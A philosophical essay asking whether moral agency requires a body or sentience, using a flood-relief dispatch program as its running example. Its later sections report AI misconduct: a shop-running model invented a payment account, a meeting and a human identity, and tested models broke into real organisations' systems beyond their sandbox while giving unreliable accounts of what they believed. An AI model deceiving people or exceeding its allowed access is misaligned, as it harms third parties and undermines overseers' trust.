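A robot's advantage might be clearest with words the volunteer didn't think to include. Someone who has carried an adult down a wet staircase knows how heavy a person is and how slippery and narrow stairs can be, and can tell that moving the woman against her will would endanger everyone. Xu and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people for words connected with movement, and a robot that had learned by lifting and carrying might do better. This knowledge matters morally because it affects what will happen to the woman, though the program could get some of it by asking the crew.

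Reading about a situation may also change how an agent judges it, even when the agent understands every word. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticise Delphi, a language model trained to give moral verdicts on short descriptions, partly because the description is the only context it gets. They cite experiments by Kathryn Francis and colleagues in which people chose differently when they read a moral dilemma and when they had to act in a virtual-reality version of it. The participants had bodies in both conditions and presumably understood the text, so a failure of understanding can't explain the difference. The result suggests that an agent trained on people's judgements about written cases will learn how people judge when they read, which may differ from how they judge when they have to act, though it doesn't show which choice was better.

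The objection is most plausible for the word "pain". On Chalmers's account, a program without senses could refer to pain and know a great deal about it while only partly possessing the concept. It could know that pain from a crushed leg is usually worse than pain from a bruise, that it may get worse on the way to the boat, and that a patient who has gone quiet may be in more danger than one who is shouting. Doctors rely on such knowledge to treat pains they have never had. But they have felt some pain and may use it as a rough measure for the rest, which neither the program nor the robot can do.

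## Whether moral judgement requires a body that can suffer

Suppose the volunteer's message is accurate and the program's word "pain" does refer to pain. An objector may still hold that the program can't judge what ought to happen at the clinic, because nothing has ever hurt it. The program may have a rule that pain is bad, but on this view it doesn't grasp *why* pain is bad, so the rule is just another instruction. Better information would make up for a faulty sensor, but not for this lack of experience. Readings from every nerve in the patient's leg would give the program more facts about the pain, but not what someone who has broken a leg knows.

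### Véliz's argument from moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends this view with a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. In that field, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person, and so cries at sad films and complains about the cold, but has no experiences. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Véliz asks instead whether a zombie could be a moral agent. Her "moral zombies" give to charity, keep promises, betray friends and attack strangers just as people do, but never feel empathy, guilt or pain.

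Véliz denies that we can coherently imagine such creatures as moral agents. She grants that we can imagine them doing good and harm, but hurricanes also do harm without being moral agents.

1. A moral agent governs itself by responding to moral reasons, and others can hold it to account.
2. To respond to something as a moral reason, an agent must understand why it matters and care about it.
3. To understand what it means to inflict pain, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
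4. To care about anything, an agent must be able to feel.
5. Algorithms do not feel.

Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz uses "sentience" to mean at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and she argues that it contributes to both moral understanding and moral motivation. On motivation, she follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some passion. When we think of doing something that might injure a person, we remember what injury feels like, and we flinch. Véliz calls this an "internal moral lab". A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them, so in her view it treats the person's struggle as an instruction rather than a reason to help. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

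Véliz challenges Moor's scale, which requires consciousness only at the top level. She holds that explicit and full ethical agents are the same category, because nothing without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

Véliz also expects machines without feelings to make mistakes because they have to follow stand-ins for what matters. A programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people cry, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate a child. The programmer can add exceptions, but the list will be as endless as Wiegel's list of forbidden acts. A current language model is unlikely to make this mistake about vaccination, because people have written about it at length. A case unlike any in the model's training would be a better test of her claim.

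People now routinely get a language model to change its answer by pointing out, in ordinary words, something it has overlooked. This weakens another of Véliz's claims, that one can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. She could reply that the words are only further input to a system that doesn't care either way. That may be right, but it depends entirely on the claim that caring requires feeling, which the model's behaviour no longer supports.

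### Two dispatchers

People differ in what they have felt, so we can test these claims by considering two hypothetical dispatchers at the relief service. Ines was born unable to feel physical pain, a rare condition in which people can burn themselves without noticing. She has to decide how urgently a patient with a crushed leg needs the boat. Tomas has felt ordinary pain but has never had to flee his home. He has to decide whether to move a refugee family that has already lost one home and dreads being uprooted again.

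Véliz's view can account for Tomas. She says that someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. A similar experience usually makes empathy easier, but some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough.

Ines is a harder case for Véliz. Taken literally, the claim that one must know pain from experience implies that Ines doesn't understand what it means to break somebody's leg. Yet few people would conclude that she is not a moral agent where broken legs are concerned. Véliz can answer that Ines has been frightened, lonely and sad, and can work out from these feelings what a broken leg must be like. But this answer weakens the requirement considerably, because it allows an agent to understand a harm through very different feelings and what other people say about it.

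Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), tested twelve people who, like Ines, were born unable to feel pain. These participants judged pain from other people's faces about as well as a comparison group did, but tended to rate it lower when they watched films of injuries with the victim's reaction hidden. Their lack of experience therefore impaired their judgement mainly when they had only the injury to go on, and seeing a face could make up for much of it. Ines might do well to ask how the patient looks and sounds. All twelve could feel other things, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent with no feelings at all would judge pain.

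Véliz uses psychopaths as an example. They can be highly intelligent and accurately report what other people think is wrong, but they show no guilt or remorse, and some philosophers conclude that they are not full moral agents. Véliz cites evidence that the psychopaths who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous, and suggests that dulled feeling may be part of the explanation. This is a correlation, and psychopaths do feel pain, so their case is better evidence that sentience is not enough for moral agency, which Véliz accepts, than that it is necessary.

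### Bodies that do not feel

Like Himma's strict definition of a moral agent, Véliz's argument excludes both the program and the robot at the landing stage. Véliz says she uses "algorithms", "robots" and "AI" more or less interchangeably. If a floating tree bends the robot's arm, a sensor registers the damage and the program plans around it, but nothing suggests that the robot feels pain.

Her argument supports the *embodiment* objection only if feeling requires a body. She thinks this is plausible. A faster heartbeat is part of being excited, gooseflesh is part of being awestruck, and perhaps only biological bodies can be sentient. But she raises this only as a possibility, without arguing for it. The human evidence is hard to interpret. People who have lost a leg often still feel pain in it, so someone can feel pain in a body part that is gone. But they still have a living brain and nervous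 system.

The conclusion about the flood case is the same whether or not feeling requires a living body. If it does, neither the robot nor the program can feel. If it doesn't, a program might feel too, unless the objector can explain why motors and a camera would make the difference. The objection is therefore about sentience, and giving the program a robot body would not answer it.

### What an agent's body might lead it to value

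A body might contribute to moral concern without hurting, by putting an agent in the situations that morality is for. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, argues along these lines against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that a machine could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, such as counting grains of sand. Cruz thinks Bostrom has pictured intelligence as something cut off from the world. A machine as generally intelligent as a person would have to be embodied, he argues, and it would then face the same conditions that gave rise to human morality:

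- resources are finite, so agents whose goals conflict must find some way to settle who gets what;
- agents achieve more by working with others than alone, so they have to treat others as more than obstacles;
- agents live among tools, writing and institutions, which depend on shared conventions.

Cruz concludes that such machines' values would differ from ours no more than human values differ from one another. He doesn't predict that they would behave well, since people share these foundations and often behave badly.

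The flood program already faces all three conditions. It has one boat for two shelters, it can achieve nothing without the crew, and it works through maps, records and a language that people made. If these conditions produce moral concern, the program doesn't need a robot body to face them. Cruz nearly concedes this, since he accepts virtual bodies as equivalent to physical ones for his argument.

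Agents can also face the same problems and solve them differently. Cruz lists conflict and deception among the ways agents might settle a dispute over resources. He replies that a machine whose goals differed too much from ours would not seem intelligent to us, and he ranks dogs second only to people in open-ended intelligence because they fit so well into human social life. But this only addresses which machines we would call intelligent, and a program that cheated the clinic out of its boat would do the same harm whether or not we called it intelligent.

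McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, places more weight on the differences between bodies. What a being can physically do shapes its options, and through them its preferences and values. McKeown's example is Samantha, the conscious operating system in the film *Her*, whose mind is spread across computers, phones and networks. She and a man named Theodore fall in love, but she tells him that she is also in love with hundreds of other people and is talking to thousands of other operating systems at the same time. She can't make him understand why this doesn't lessen her love for him, and McKeown attributes this failure partly to their physical differences.

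McKeown asks what people would owe to such beings and assumes that all of them are at least sentient. The paper also suggests a worry about judgement. An agent that can be in many places at once might not see why it matters to put a mother and her child in the same boat. The flood program and the robot, neither of which has a body much like a human one, could make this mistake. A machine whose arms a mechanic can replace in an afternoon might also think too little of a lost hand. Samantha, however, has strong preferences and attachments although she has no body in the usual sense. If her story is coherent, an unusual physical form leads to unusual values, but it doesn't follow that a being without limbs would value nothing.

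### The disgust experiments

For a time, psychologists seemed to have direct evidence that the body takes part in moral judgement. Cruz cites work by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who asked people about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it. They argued that people's verdicts on this harmless act depended on how it made them feel. Cruz also cites evidence that dirty surroundings and bad smells affect people's judgements of unrelated acts. If people tell right from wrong this way, an agent without a body that can feel disgust lacks something people use to judge.

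*Effects of Core Disgust and Moral Disgust on Moral Judgment* describes the amplification hypothesis, the idea that feeling disgusted makes wrong acts seem more wrong. Experimenters test it by disgusting people with something unrelated to the act they are judging. In 2011, for instance, Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported that people who had just swallowed a bitter drink judged misdeeds more harshly than people who had drunk water or something sweet. A group of laboratories repeated this experiment together and reported in 2020 that they did not find the effect.

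*People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* describes a meta-analysis that pooled many experiments and found that disgust had a small effect on moral judgements when it was unrelated to what was being judged. After the analysts corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

Other experiments leave it unclear whether disgust is the right feeling to study. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The people with a hand in ice water judged offences most harshly, especially moderately serious ones. In a second experiment, people touching the imitation vomit recommended heavier punishment for offences against purity (acts that strike people as unclean or degrading)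 than for other offences, while people touching ice water recommended heavier punishment for the other offences.

Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, found that across 40 scenarios judgements of immorality correlated most strongly with anger. After they controlled for anger, the correlation with disgust was weak, at 0.22. In another 22 scenarios, people mostly reported disgust when the story hinted at sources of infection, such as blood, whether or not anybody had done wrong. Kayyal and colleagues suggest that people often say "disgusting" when they mean they are angry. *Age and moral disgust* confirms that easily disgusted people tend to judge more severely, but a lasting difference between people doesn't show that a passing sensation changes anybody's judgement. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review,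 finds little agreement except that people use the language of disgust about some moral offences and sometimes feel it.

A firmer result would not have helped the objector much. If a dispatcher's freezing hand makes her want a longer sentence for a looter, her body is interfering with her judgement. Cruz expects a machine without such reactions to seem "off" to people, and perhaps it would, but it might treat the looter more fairly. The experiments tested momentary sensations in adults, such as the taste of a bitter drink, so they leave open the possibility that children need to feel hurt and comfort to learn what morality is about.

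### Moral agency without feelings

Several philosophers deny that an agent has to feel anything. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), propose what they call "mind-less morality". They first choose a level of abstraction, meaning a set of observable features by which to describe a system. At that level, the system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- it responds to its surroundings by changing its state;
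- it can change its state without an outside stimulus;
- it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Morality is then a threshold on the observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For the flood, the threshold might be that no patient who depends on oxygen waits more than an hour. The program could then be a moral agent, provided it can revise its own rules, and a good one if it always got the boat there in time.

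Ines and Tomas also count as moral agents on this definition, regardless of what either has felt, because it leaves out everything that was in dispute. If Ines meets the one-hour limit, it makes no difference whether she understands why an hour without oxygen is terrible or has just been told to watch the clock. Floridi and Sanders say openly that they want to avoid questions about mental states. That may be sensible for monitoring software, but it doesn't answer Véliz, who asks whether the program understands the point of the limit, which somebody else had to set.

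In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, a paper he later published with Tae Wan Kim, Hooker (2018) argues that an agent needs reasons for what it does but doesn't need emotions. He counts behaviour as action if it can be explained both by causes, such as circuits or nerves, and by reasons that the agent could give. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by causes, because nobody can sensibly say that the mosquito thought it over. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when asked why, says that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to keep away from water. If its owner can regularly get reasons like these from it, he may rationally treat it as an agent, even if he could also predict its behaviour from its code.

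Hooker derives ethics from the requirement that reasons be consistent. If I lie because it is convenient, I must accept that the same reason would justify anyone else in lying. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and mine would fail. My reasons then contradict themselves and can't explain what I did, so on Hooker's account I haven't acted. He therefore says that a truly autonomous machine is an ethical one.

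Both dispatchers pass easily. Ines can explain why the crushed leg comes first, and Tomas can explain why the family should stay where it is. The program also passes if the reasons it gives actually account for its decisions. But Hooker bases concern for other people's welfare on consistency. If I pursue happiness for its own sake, he argues, I must value anyone's happiness, because I can't claim that only mine counts. This argument applies to Ines, who wants to be happy, but not to a program that has never sought its own happiness. The program would still have to avoid lying to the patients or obstructing their plans, but the argument gives it no reason to relieve their pain.

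Engineers could give the program that goal. Hooker thinks they can choose many of a machine's aims without making it less autonomous, since we get many of ours from nature and society. Véliz would say that this only adds another item to the program's list of goals. Hooker could fairly reply that people didn't choose to mind pain either.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) is the most direct answer to Véliz. Semler distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, which is having information available for memory and reasoning. Semler argues that moral agents need access consciousness, but that none of four capacities central to moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness.

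Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often don't feel like anything. A lecturer who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may feel no longing for it.

Pain is one of our moral concepts, and feeling pain adds something to that concept. But we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use whenever somebody else is hurt. It covers the facts that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this third-person concept is enough for an agent to know its obligations.

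Responding to moral reasons means noticing what matters, counting it for or against an action, and being ready to decide differently if the reasons change. Suppose a man can get home faster by a path, but would injure a bystander by taking it. He responds to reasons if he sees the injury as a reason against that path and would take the path if it were clear. Anxiety about the bystander may help him, but he can make the same decision without it.

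Semler's account of moral understanding uses a list of reasoning abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Semler also denies that motivation has to come from feeling, since people sometimes help because it is right, regardless of how it makes them feel. For example, an exhausted nurse may feel nothing and still fetch a patient's painkillers.

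Semler's account fits Ines better than Véliz's does, because Ines has the third-person concept of pain and can do everything on Hills's list. It also fits Tomas, and Semler uses cases like his as evidence. People who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally. Someone who has only felt ordinary sadness shouldn't claim on that basis to understand depression, and a depressed person could reasonably resent the claim. Nobody can imagine what an octopus feels, yet many people understand that it is wrong to torment one. Semler argues that our moral understanding in such cases doesn't come from our own experience.

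But everyone in these examples has felt *something*, and Véliz can say that this makes the rest possible. Semler recognises the objection and admits that the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler asks those who think sentience is necessary to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how a little experience of one harm could help an agent understand very different ones.

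Véliz could meet the second request. A few bad experiences might teach an agent that things can matter to someone, and it could apply this to harms it has never suffered. Tomas has minded losing things, so he can grasp that the refugee family minds losing a home, even if he can't imagine how much. This is a plausible account of how people learn, and I know of no human counterexample, since everyone has minded something. But it leaves open whether an agent could learn this another way. The refugee family can tell the program how much they dread the move and what it would do to them. If the program uses this information well in new cases, an objector has to explain why its judgement still needs something more.

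### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a way to avoid this dispute. A computer passes Turing's original test if human judges who question it can't tell its answers from a person's. Allen and his colleagues suggested a Moral Turing Test, which restricts the questions to morality. A program without a body could take this test, as it could the tests Moor proposed.

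One drawback is that a machine can fail because its answers are so good that judges recognise it. Allen and his colleagues therefore also described a comparative version, in which judges say which of two agents is less moral without knowing which is the machine.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test on the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 US adults read pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, and rated their quality without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When they were then told that a computer had written one of each pair and asked to pick it out, they did so more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore did well on the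 comparative version but failed the original, possibly because its answers seemed better than a person's.

In a later study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues set a higher human standard by comparing advice from GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), participants rated the model only slightly above the expert for morality, trustworthiness and correctness. One columnist writing for newspaper readers also can't represent all ethicists.

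In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected human and model responses to a range of moral scenarios. They asked 230 people to guess whether a machine had written each response and to say how much they agreed with it. Participants preferred the models' assessments overall, but were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had made it. Small differences in wording affected both their guesses and their agreement. The judgements also differed in substance, with the models more sensitive than people to whether a dilemma was framed in personal terms.

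These studies measure how good moral writing seems to readers. Readers may rate a fluent and considerate paragraph highly whether or not its conclusion is sound. Aharoni and colleagues warn that people may accept bad moral advice from a model because it sounds convincing. The raters also had nothing to lose by being wrong, and more capable models than the ones they rated now exist.

Comparing verdicts avoids the problem of style, and by this measure models can appear to agree closely with people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* discusses a comparison on 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological research, in which GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the paper also reports that when researchers changed a few words to alter a scenario's meaning, people's ratings shifted with the meaning, while the models'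 ratings changed much less. Véliz predicted this kind of failure for machines that follow stand-ins. However, it may be a fault of those particular models, and better training could correct it without giving a model any feelings.

People and models can also share a preference but hold it with different strength. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covers dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On a scale from 0 (a feature makes no difference) to 1 (it always decides the matter), the number of lives at stake scored about 0.6 for people and over 0.9 for the GPT-4 models, which came close to treating saving more lives as a fixed rule. A relief service would want to know this before the flood, because the larger group, at the school, is in less danger than the smaller one at the clinic.

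### Good verdicts, understanding and responsibility

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human moral discussion, so they will probably reproduce common verdicts on common cases whether or not they understand the reasons. The rewording experiment is more informative than a count of agreements because it tests whether the verdict changes when the reasons do. A relief service could run the same test on its flood reports, for example by changing only the amount of oxygen left.

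If a program consistently passed such tests, that would be good evidence that it has moral understanding in Semler's sense. Passing them could never satisfy Véliz, because a moral zombie would by definition pass them all. Her objection doesn't depend on how well the program judges, so someone who accepts it should not expect the program to send the boat to the wrong place. The objection is therefore a much weaker reason to distrust the program's decisions than it first appears, although it may still be a reason not to praise or blame the program for them.

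Véliz thinks the stakes are highest for blame. Locking up a robot that feels nothing would be only a show of punishment, and if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and deploy them may escape responsibility. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* offers some evidence that this can happen. In its experiment with about a hundred people, participants who were led to see more of a mind in an AI system held the system more responsible for a wrong and the company behind it less responsible, though both differences were small and only just statistically significant. Warm and confident language can have a similar influence, since *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links human-like cues in conversation to people's readiness to attribute a mind and moral qualities to a system. The well-written justifications that earn a model high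 marks in a Moral Turing Test may therefore also draw blame away from its makers.

Philosophers who accept artificial moral agents can share this concern. Véliz reports that Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or bad action, and responsible only if it also has the right mental states. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* disagrees with them, arguing that a program that can't modify the table of rules controlling it is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Hooker would ask which incentives lead to good behaviour instead of who is "really" responsible. He points to the rule in American product law that makes manufacturers liable for defects however careful they have been.

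In the sense used by the embodiment objection, an ethical agent does not have to be open to blame. The flood program could therefore reason well enough to be an ethical agent while the relief service remained responsible for letting it choose. If the program sends the boat to the school and a patient at the clinic dies, the family can demand an explanation from the program, and may get a good one, but they will have to seek compensation from the people who put it in charge.

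## How an agent without a body changes the world

Premise 1 of the embodiment objection requires an ethical agent to change the human world as well as assess it. Even if the program judges the flood well, it does not help the nine people in the clinic until the boat moves. An objector can therefore grant that the program has evidence, understanding and concern, and still hold that something without a body can only observe.

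### DeBaets's requirement of real effects

DeBaets lists four requirements for moral agency: embodiment, learning, empathy and an orientation towards the good. She requires embodiment because a moral agent must have a "real impact in the physical world", and she thinks morality can't be real if it is wholly virtual. She adds that embodiment lets an agent respond to the consequences of its decisions and learn from them.

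DeBaets uses "learning" to mean that an agent changes how it makes decisions, as well as collecting facts. Suppose the program sends the boat under a bridge and the crew reports that it got stuck. A program that only stores facts would record the problem with that bridge, while one that learns would start checking the headroom before choosing any route. She thinks a more advanced agent might even revise the moral rules it started with, though it would have to keep some of its original goals to avoid becoming dangerous.

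DeBaets defines embodiment broadly. An agent can decide and act in the same place, as people do, decide in one place and act in another, or spread its decisions and actions over several places. She requires only a close link between a particular decision-maker and particular concrete actions. If the relief service connects the program to the boat's motor, the program meets this condition, because it decides in the server room and acts on the river. DeBaets also describes a robot's embodiment as that of a "mobile computing system". This fits badly with the rest of her account, because requiring mobility would exclude a decision centre that never leaves its building, which she has already allowed.

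It is less clear whether the program meets the condition when it can only send orders to a crew. The crew aren't part of its body, since they can refuse. But a crew that normally obeys is about as reliable a link between the order and the boat as a radio that sometimes drops out. Nobody would say that a human dispatcher who gave the same order had done nothing. DeBaets's argument requires an agent to have an effect on the world, which it can do without a body.

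The word "physical" also adds little to her argument. An effect matters morally when it makes someone better or worse off. A program that deletes the only record of a patient's penicillin allergy makes a tiny physical change to a disk, but the patient may die as a result, while a robot that moves a tonne of gravel may make no difference to anyone. DeBaets herself includes financial-market programs among the machines that already have ethically significant effects, although she doesn't regard them as moral agents.

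### Devices, records and people

Software can affect people's lives by controlling devices, by changing records and money, and by influencing what people do.

An agent without a body comes closest to having one when it controls a device directly. A program might run the boat's motor or open a sluice gate, as the laptop in Winfield's experiments steered a robot over a wireless network. The result depends on the machinery, and the program can often measure that result, for example by reading the boat's position.

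When the program pays for fuel, only the figures in two accounts have to change at that moment. The seller then hands over the fuel because she trusts the bank. Changing records can affect the world because people and institutions treat the records as settling who owns what and who may do what. A robot has no advantage here, since it would have to pay through the same bank.

A software agent can change the most by influencing people, because people can do nearly everything a robot can and much more. This is also its least certain method, since people may refuse or misunderstand. Unlike controlling a motor, it raises the moral question of whether the program gave people good reasons to act or misled them.

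### An experiment on charitable donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of influence with real money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for cash prizes. The study compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model the researchers had instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

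The experiment involved 2,888 people recruited online. Each had a text conversation with the model, with a canvasser, or with a model that talked about something unrelated, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

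About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect of either the model or the canvassers on how much people gave. That matters to a charity that wants regular donors, but the original donations were still made, and a short-lived effect is enough for a program that needs a crew to make one trip.

Everyone in the experiment communicated in text, so the canvassers lost any advantage their bodies might have given them. Hackenburg and colleagues allow that rapport and "embodied empathy" may count for more face to face, although they cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The sums were also small, and the participants had signed up for a study. The result shows that a program without a body can move people to act, though a body might still help it.

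The study also doesn't show that the program acted ethically, because the researchers chose both the goal and the method. In their related experiments on political opinions, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing when a partner had told them something false. A flood program with this ability could persuade a crew to make a dangerous trip by sending more claims than they had time to check.

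### A shop run by a language model

An agent that can change things may still be badly mistaken about what it is and what it can do. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. It couldn't lift anything, so it asked Andon Labs staff to restock the shop.

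The model changed things in the office. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it began ordering metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It gave away goods and handed out discount codes to people who pressed it for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned a discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Although the model received plenty of feedback, it fell short of the learning DeBaets requires.

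On 31 March the model referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry things, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, where it learned that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After giving employees this explanation, it stopped claiming to be a person.

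Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but it acknowledges that parts of the set-up were misleading. For instance, the model had been told it was using email when it was using the messaging system, and Andon Labs was secretly playing the wholesaler. The software developer Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the model's instructions, which begin "You are the owner of a vending machine." These instructions may have encouraged the mistake, because in the text a language model learns from, the owner of a small shop is nearly always a human who can carry a box to a customer. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain why the shop ran for some time before the claims began.

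The episode gives the objector a good example. People don't normally need evidence to know whether they have arms. But a living body doesn't guarantee such knowledge. After some strokes, patients with a paralysed arm insist they can move it, and may say they have just done so. Those patients have brain damage, however, while nothing in the shop had broken.

These mistakes matter morally because an agent that is wrong about its abilities will make promises it can't keep. A customer in the office might have waited for a snack that never came. If the flood program told the clinic's volunteer that it was coming to fetch the patients itself, he might stop looking for another boat.

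Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The model now always had access to what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a human had to approve every purchase. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic describes no further claims by the model to have a body. But Anthropic had changed the models, tools and instructions together, so nobody can tell which change was responsible, or whether the episode would have recurred without any of them.

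The remaining mistakes had little to do with lacking a body. The model was ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire him as a guard for less than the minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted on a name for its manager, and ended up announcing that another employee was the new chief executive. A robot arm would have let the model stack the shelves, but would not have helped it learn which contracts were legal or who could appoint a manager.

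The manager was another Claude model, which Anthropic had added to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model, which would have made the manager a less reliable check on the shopkeeper.

### Tests that affected real organisations

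In 2026, agents got into the systems of real organisations while their developers were testing their computer security skills. In July, models under test at OpenAI gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) stated that the test was not meant to give them direct internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to complete their evaluations, and training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour involved. This explanation leaves open whether the models thought Hugging Face was a real company or part of the test.

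Anthropic published extracts from its models' written reasoning, so more is known about how they described their situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face case, staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, the model was told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's computers, and that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A mistake in the set-up gave it internet access, and it entered a real organisation's systems.

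| Model | What it took its situation to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | Continued until time ran out, affecting 15 outside systems |
| Internal research model | Took the internet for a replica, then realised it was real | Stopped when it realised this |

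Mythos 5 wrote early on that what it was planning would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then argued that the internet was a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that somebody had staged the scene.

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. It said the models had acted on a false belief that was arguably reasonable given their instructions. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, which dated from January, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs to make such strong claims about what they believed.

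The investigators took each piece of information that Mythos 5 received during its run and showed it, without the context, to separate copies of the same model. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, so the model was capable of reading the evidence correctly. During the run, however, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming information that way about 1% of the time. It called the information part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored the question of whether the system was real.

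The investigators also replayed parts of the run with changes. At one decision point, the model wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when they added signs that it was. Yet the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. A line stating that the connection led to the public internet stopped the model from continuing as planned, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more steps since reading it.

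These figures warrant some caution because the replays began partway through a run in which the model had already been acting badly, and Anthropic relied on other language models to classify many of the results. The accounts also come from the developers themselves. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents separately.

### Whether a body would have prevented the errors

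An objector can see these incidents as confirmation, because the models could affect organisations all over the world but couldn't reliably tell where they were. A burglar can see and touch the office he breaks into, whereas a software agent has only the text and data that reach it, and somebody could have invented all of it. Developers often train and test models in invented settings, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is frequently right. According to Anthropic, the internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and still got the wrong answer.

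People can also make this kind of mistake when they work through screens, even though they have bodies. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared as a massive Soviet missile attack. Having bodies and knowing what building they were in did not help the officers on duty determine whether the missiles were real. They found out by checking radar and satellites, which showed no missiles. A robot's controlling program can be fooled too, if engineers train it on invented camera images and later connect it to a real camera. The uncertainty arises because agents with and without bodies depend on channels that other people can fill with invented data.

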